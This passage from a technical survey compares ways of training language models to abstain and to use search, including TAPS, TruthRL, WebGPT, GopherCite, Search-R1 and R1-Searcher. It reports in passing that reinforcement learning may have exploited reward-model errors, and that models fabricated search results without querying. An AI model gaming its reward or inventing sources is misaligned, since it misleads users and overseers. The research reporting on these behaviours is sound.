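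Other methods adjust the reward for each question. *CalibraRL* (2026) and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), both for models that use retrieved information, give a larger reward for abstaining when the model's own answers to a question are less reliable.

### Withholding answers after training

An alternative is to train the model only for accuracy and decide afterwards which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS. They ran GRPO with a binary reward, had the model answer every question, and withheld the answers for which a separate confidence score was too low.

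They compared this with training a model to abstain, with both methods answering the same share of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right isn't necessarily better at choosing when to answer than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without retrieval. The table shows the share of answered questions that were answered wrongly, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Within each row, every method answered the same number of questions. Semantic entropy measures confidence by sampling ten answers and checking how much their meanings vary, while the probe uses the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is correct.

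| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

UCPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts the advantage of abstentions during training. In the version of R-Tuning used here, unlike the one in *TruthRL*, the model always gives an answer and then labels it "sure" or "unsure". Answers labeled "unsure" count as abstentions.

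R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than withholding some of the original model's answers. TruthRL did better than withholding answers, and about as well as TAPS. Across three abstention rewards, TAPS with the probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate over all 27 was 1.5 points lower on average. This lead came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's error rate was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average.

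#### Better answers or better abstentions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then asked why TruthRL beat withholding answers from the original model. Counting from the original model's answers,

wrong answers left = wrong at first − (corrected − spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA imply that the original model gets about 398 out of 1,000 questions wrong. TruthRL answers 727 and abstains on 273, including 235 that the original model got wrong. It also corrects about 45 more wrong answers than it introduces. This leaves 118 wrong answers, or 16.2% of those given. Semantic entropy withholds 237 wrong answers, slightly more than TruthRL, but corrects none, which leaves 161 wrong answers, or 22.1% of those given.

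The pattern held on average across the nine combinations. About 84% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy and only 59% for a weaker confidence score, the average probability of the answer's tokens. TruthRL's advantage over a strong confidence score therefore came from better answers, which fits the evidence that GRPO can improve recall.

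Training for accuracy alone provided the same benefit. It raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points. It also made some confidence scores less reliable, especially for Llama, but the probe remained reliable because the researchers refitted it to the trained model.

TAPS is also easier to adjust, because the number of questions the model answers can be changed without retraining by moving the confidence threshold. Adding a confidence score to TruthRL can only make it answer fewer questions, because it produces no answer when it abstains. However, TAPS needs an extra step at inference, which takes little compute with a probe but ten more samples per question with semantic entropy.

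## Training models that search before answering

A model that is unsure of an answer can also search for it, so the answer need not be in its parameters. But the model may fail to search when it should, search for the wrong thing, or trust the wrong passage, so training has to improve all three decisions.

In an example from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two models were asked in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained to search looked up the fragrance, found that it was by Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and correctly answered McComb, Mississippi.

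Training usually gives one reward at the end for the whole sequence of searches. If the answer is right, training reinforces every query before it, including unnecessary ones. In the example, the model searched a third time, for the location of McComb, when it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model checking its work, but *SAAS* (2026) treats excessive searching as a problem that needs its own training method.

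### Choosing the best of many answers

In early experiments, sampling many answers worked better than reinforcement learning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote text. The model then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

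They first used SFT on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then had people compare pairs of the models' answers and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, for best-of-64, which had the SFT model write 64 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted reward.

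People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the SFT model 68% of the time, but preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those same single answers only 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question and lets the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Reinforcement learning made the model's outputs less varied, which leaves less to choose from, and it may have exploited errors in the reward model. Carefully tuning the SFT baseline also closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning.

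*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports a more mixed result for GopherCite, which is built on a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends the question to Google instead of writing its own queries, reads the pages and gives an answer with a word-for-word quote as evidence. The table shows how often people judged the answer to be both plausible and supported by the quote.

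| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning did better on single answers. After selection among several answers, it fell behind on Natural Questions but stayed ahead on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the answers and that its training used more ELI5 questions. But they scored only 115 Natural Questions, so the reversal depends on about six questions and may be chance.

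#### Selecting answers is not the same as training on them

Nakano and colleagues call best-of-64 "rejection sampling", but it differs from RFT because it selects an answer each time someone asks a question and doesn't change the model. Every question requires 64 answers and 64 calls to the reward model. RFT selects answers during training and fine-tunes the model on them, after which the model generates only one answer per question. The 68% result therefore doesn't show how well RFT would have worked.

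The SFT model in GopherCite is closer to RFT, because it was trained on the original model's own answers that human raters had approved. With one answer per question, reinforcement learning beat it by about 10 points on both question sets. Either gap alone could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain both.

Choosing among sampled answers may work better with search than without it. Majority voting barely helped Yang and colleagues' closed-book models. A reward model has an easier task when the answer comes with a quote, because it can check whether the quote supports the answer without having learned the fact.

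A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, people judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22.2% to be true and informative.

### How Search-R1 works

Jin and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, to train models to search. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

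The prompt tells the model to reason first and to search if it lacks knowledge. To search, the model writes a query between two markers. Generation then pauses while the system finds the three most relevant passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. The model reads them, reasons again, and either searches again or answers. It can take up to four such steps. If it neither searches nor answers, the system adds a note telling it to rethink.

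The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for searching. *s3* (2025), which describes a later search agent, notes that this one reward has to guide both the queries and the answers. It also notes that Search-R1 used 170,000 training examples from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

#### Masking the retrieved text

A rollout now contains text that the model didn't write. Its probability is a product of two parts:

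P(rollout) = P(the model's own tokens) × P(the search results, given the queries)

The second part depends on the search engine, not on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. The correct update therefore sums ∇ log π only over tokens the model wrote. Jin and colleagues do this by masking the retrieved passages, which leaves them out of both the loss and the KL penalty.

Without the mask, a correct answer would also train the model to write the retrieved Wikipedia passages, and a wrong answer could make it less likely to write them, neither of which helps it search. With PPO, masking raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1% for the 7-billion-parameter base model and from 26.2% to 30.3% for the smaller one.

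### What Search-R1's scores compare

The table shows exact-match accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models on seven benchmarks. Bamboogle and the three benchmarks above it have questions that require several facts. "One retrieval" means that an untrained model received passages retrieved with the original question.

| | No training, no search | One retrieval | SFT | Reinforcement learning without search | Search-R1 |
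|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4% | 34.9% | 31.8% | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | 40.8% | 58.5% | 35.4% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 14.0% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 20.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | 18.3% | 29.9% | 21.7% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0% | 23.5% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 12.0% | 20.8% | 11.2% | 29.6% | 43.2% |
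| Average | 18.1% | 30.4% | 20.7% | 27.6% | 43.1% |

Search-R1 scored more than twice as high as SFT on average, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two training methods. The SFT model appears to have answered from memory, since it scored lower on PopQA than the untrained model did without search. *StepSearch* (2025), a later method with similar baselines, lists its SFT model as having no search engine.

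Comparing the two models trained with reinforcement learning is more informative, because both had the same kind of reward, which favored matching the wording of the references. Search-R1's 15.5-point lead over the trained model that did not search therefore comes mostly from searching. Its 12.7-point lead over the untrained model with one retrieval is harder to interpret, because the untrained model had not learned that wording, and much of the exact-match gain in Ma and Hewitt's closed-book experiment came from format.

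The benefit was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter models. The better of the two versions of Search-R1 averaged 32.5%, compared with 27.0% for one retrieval.

Retrieving more passages per search didn't always improve accuracy, which averaged 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage often doesn't contain the answer, while five include more irrelevant text, which may teach the model not to rely on what it retrieves.

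#### A test of contrast

Jin and colleagues used PPO for these results and also tried GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps. GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO with three of the four models and 8.1 points lower with the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter base model.

They then varied the number of rollouts per question for that model. It averaged 35.0% with five rollouts, 36.3% with three and 41.0% with one. They note that GRPO with a single rollout becomes standard REINFORCE. If this means there is no baseline, the model gets only positive feedback.

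On that reading, the version that ignored wrong answers did best. This is weak evidence that fresh samples matter more than contrast between right and wrong answers, because stability may explain the difference. Runs with larger groups were more likely to collapse, and Jin and colleagues evaluated collapsed runs at an earlier checkpoint.

### SFT on another model's searches

A fairer SFT baseline trains on complete examples of searching. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison, using 4,768 good solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for SFT. Most of these solutions included searches.

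The reinforcement learning had two stages. In the first, the model received 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the correct format, whether or not its answer was right. In the second, the reward was the answer's F1 score, with a penalty for bad formatting. F1 is twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference, divided by the total number of words in both. For the reference "Oasis", the answer "the band Oasis" would score 2 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

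The table shows how often the answer contained the reference. Bamboogle was not in the training data.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 49.5% | 54.5% | 46.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 65.4% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 47.0% | 51.0% | 46.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 59.4% | 50.4% | 58.2% |

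Reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher for both models. Song and colleagues conclude that it also generalizes better, but its lead was smallest on the new benchmark, at 6.4 points for Qwen and 3.8 for Llama. Reinforcement learning also used much more data, with 16 rollouts for each of about 8,000 questions.

The models' responses showed that the model trained with supervised fine-tuning relied too much on its memory. When asked when the last British king from the House of Hanover died, it wrongly recalled that the king was George III, searched for the date of his death and answered 1820. The model trained with reinforcement learning first searched for who the last king was, found that it was William IV, and then found that he died in 1837.

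The choice of reward had a large effect too. When exact match replaced F1 as the reward, Qwen's average fell from 60.6% to 39.7%. Rewarding any answer that contained the reference answer gave 59.5%, but the model often wrote long answers with extra information. Before Song and colleagues tightened the format rules, models also sometimes made up search results without sending a query.

#### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

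Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined SFT and reinforcement learning in *RAG-R1*. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer HotpotQA questions using search, then used the solutions with correct answers for SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. They cut each solution into pieces so that the smaller model never had to reproduce a retrieved passage. After SFT, they trained it with PPO and an exact-match reward.

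The second stage used questions chosen to be hard but possible. The larger model had got about half of them wrong at first, then right at least once in up to ten more attempts. It had got the rest right the first time. The table gives average exact match on four benchmarks for a version that sends one query at a time and one that can send up to three at once.

| Training | One query | Up to three queries |
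|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| SFT only | 34.4% | 37.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on unfiltered questions | 36.5% | 41.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on chosen questions | 39.2% | 41.9% |

Combining SFT with reinforcement learning did best in both versions, with one query at a time and with several. With one query at a time, reinforcement learning added 4.8 points to SFT after filtering out training questions that seemed impossible to answer, but only 2.1 without filtering. Filtering made much less difference with several queries.

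SFT outperformed reinforcement learning here but scored 10 points lower than reinforcement learning in *R1-Searcher*. The source of the SFT data may explain part of the difference. Tan and colleagues used examples from a model ten times as large as the one they trained, while Song and colleagues used examples from a model of about the same size. The reinforcement learning methods also differed. Song and colleagues first rewarded the model just for searching, while Tan and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, on questions that were often hard even for the 72-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model starting without SFT probably received few rewards on them.

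Reinforcement learning alone can do better than it did in that ablation. Tan and colleagues tested R1-Searcher on the same four benchmarks, where it averaged 37.0%, above their SFT-only model with one query but below the combination.

### Iterated RFT and reinforcement learning

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can search the web and open pages. After the same SFT stage, they continued training one arm with GRPO and another with several rounds of RFT. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, mostly F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. Search-o1 prompts a model to search without further training.

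| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-o1, no training | 37.5 | 34.1 |
| SFT, then iterated RFT | 46.4 | 41.1 |
| Search-R1 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.0 | 52.9 |

GRPO beat iterated RFT by almost 12 points on both models. RFT achieved about 40% of GRPO's gain over the Search-o1 baseline, similar to its share for Llama on Natural Questions in Yang and colleagues' closed-book comparison. RFT itself probably contributed less than that, because some of the gain must come from the SFT stage.

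Zeng and colleagues attribute GRPO's better results to its more efficient sampling and its use of wrong answers. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

None of these experiments with search agents included DPO. The closest evidence comes from *TruthRL*, where the documents were already in the prompt and repeated rounds of DPO matched GRPO's accuracy but produced more wrong answers. Training a search agent with DPO would require masking the retrieved text, since the preferred and rejected rollouts would usually contain different passages.

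### When SFT is useful as a first stage

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Suppose a question needs two searches, and the model searches twice in only 2% of its rollouts. A group of 16 rollouts has about a 28% chance of containing at least one two-search rollout, and that rollout may still fail. If SFT raises the rate to 50%, nearly every group contains several.

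Zeng and colleagues designed their SFT data to encourage more tool use. When they prompted Qwen3-32B to use the tools, it made an average of 1.4 calls per question and almost never opened a page. Giving it a random plan of searches and page visits raised the average to 2.1 calls, but it followed the plan only 28% of the time. Adding a hint at the start of each step, such as a suggestion to search again, raised the average to 4.4 calls, and the model followed the plan 77% of the time. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer and used another model to make the hints sound more natural.

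Models that began reinforcement learning after this SFT searched more and scored higher than models that began after ordinary SFT or without any SFT. All three used more tools as training went on, but the other two never caught up. Making rollouts more alike by lowering the sampling temperature reduced the average score on the multi-step benchmarks from 65.0 to 59.2.

Small models may need the most help learning to search. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters stopped searching when trained with Search-R1's method and scored below 10% on exact match. With two other methods, it kept searching two or more times per question and reached 19%. The paper also reports that GRPO improved models that had already been trained with SFT on a large set of search examples.

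SFT isn't always necessary. Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter base model learned to search more often from the answer reward alone. A reward for searching can also replace SFT. Song and colleagues first trained their Llama model with this reward on 350 questions, which was enough to keep it searching. Without that stage, the model stopped searching and answered directly.

SFT is therefore most useful when the starting model rarely searches, gives up after one search or can't follow the format, and when a stronger model can supply good examples. Newer systems still use SFT before RL. *GrepSeek* (2026), for example, uses SFT on synthetic searches, then 200 steps of GRPO.

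### Why results about recall may not carry over

In closed-book training, SFT can do harm by teaching facts that the model doesn't know. If a retrieved passage contains the answer, the same training example mainly teaches the model to take the answer from the passage. This may be why SFT raised accuracy in *TruthRL* only with retrieval. Avoiding the harm depends on including the passage during training. If SFT has taught a model to answer from memory and the model doesn't use the search engine it is given, search won't improve its answers.

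Imitating a stronger model may also work better for search than for recalling facts. A small model can learn from a large one to split a question into parts and look up each one, even if it hasn't memorized the answers. It can't easily copy the large model's knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues found that a distilled model recalled facts less well than a reasoning model.

A closed-book model is limited by the facts it holds. Search removes that limit but adds another, since no amount of training helps if the search engine can't find the right passage. Song and colleagues trained their model with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When they connected it to Google instead, its score on Bamboogle rose by 18% in relative terms. They hadn't trained it further, so better recall can't explain the rise.

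Reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model sometimes succeeding, whether or not it can search. With search, SFT can make success much more likely without teaching the model the answer.

Training with search may still improve a model's recall of facts as a side effect. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning without search averaged 27.6%, compared with 18.1% for an untrained model, though some of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Testing Search-R1 with its search engine switched off would show how much of its accuracy comes from better recall.
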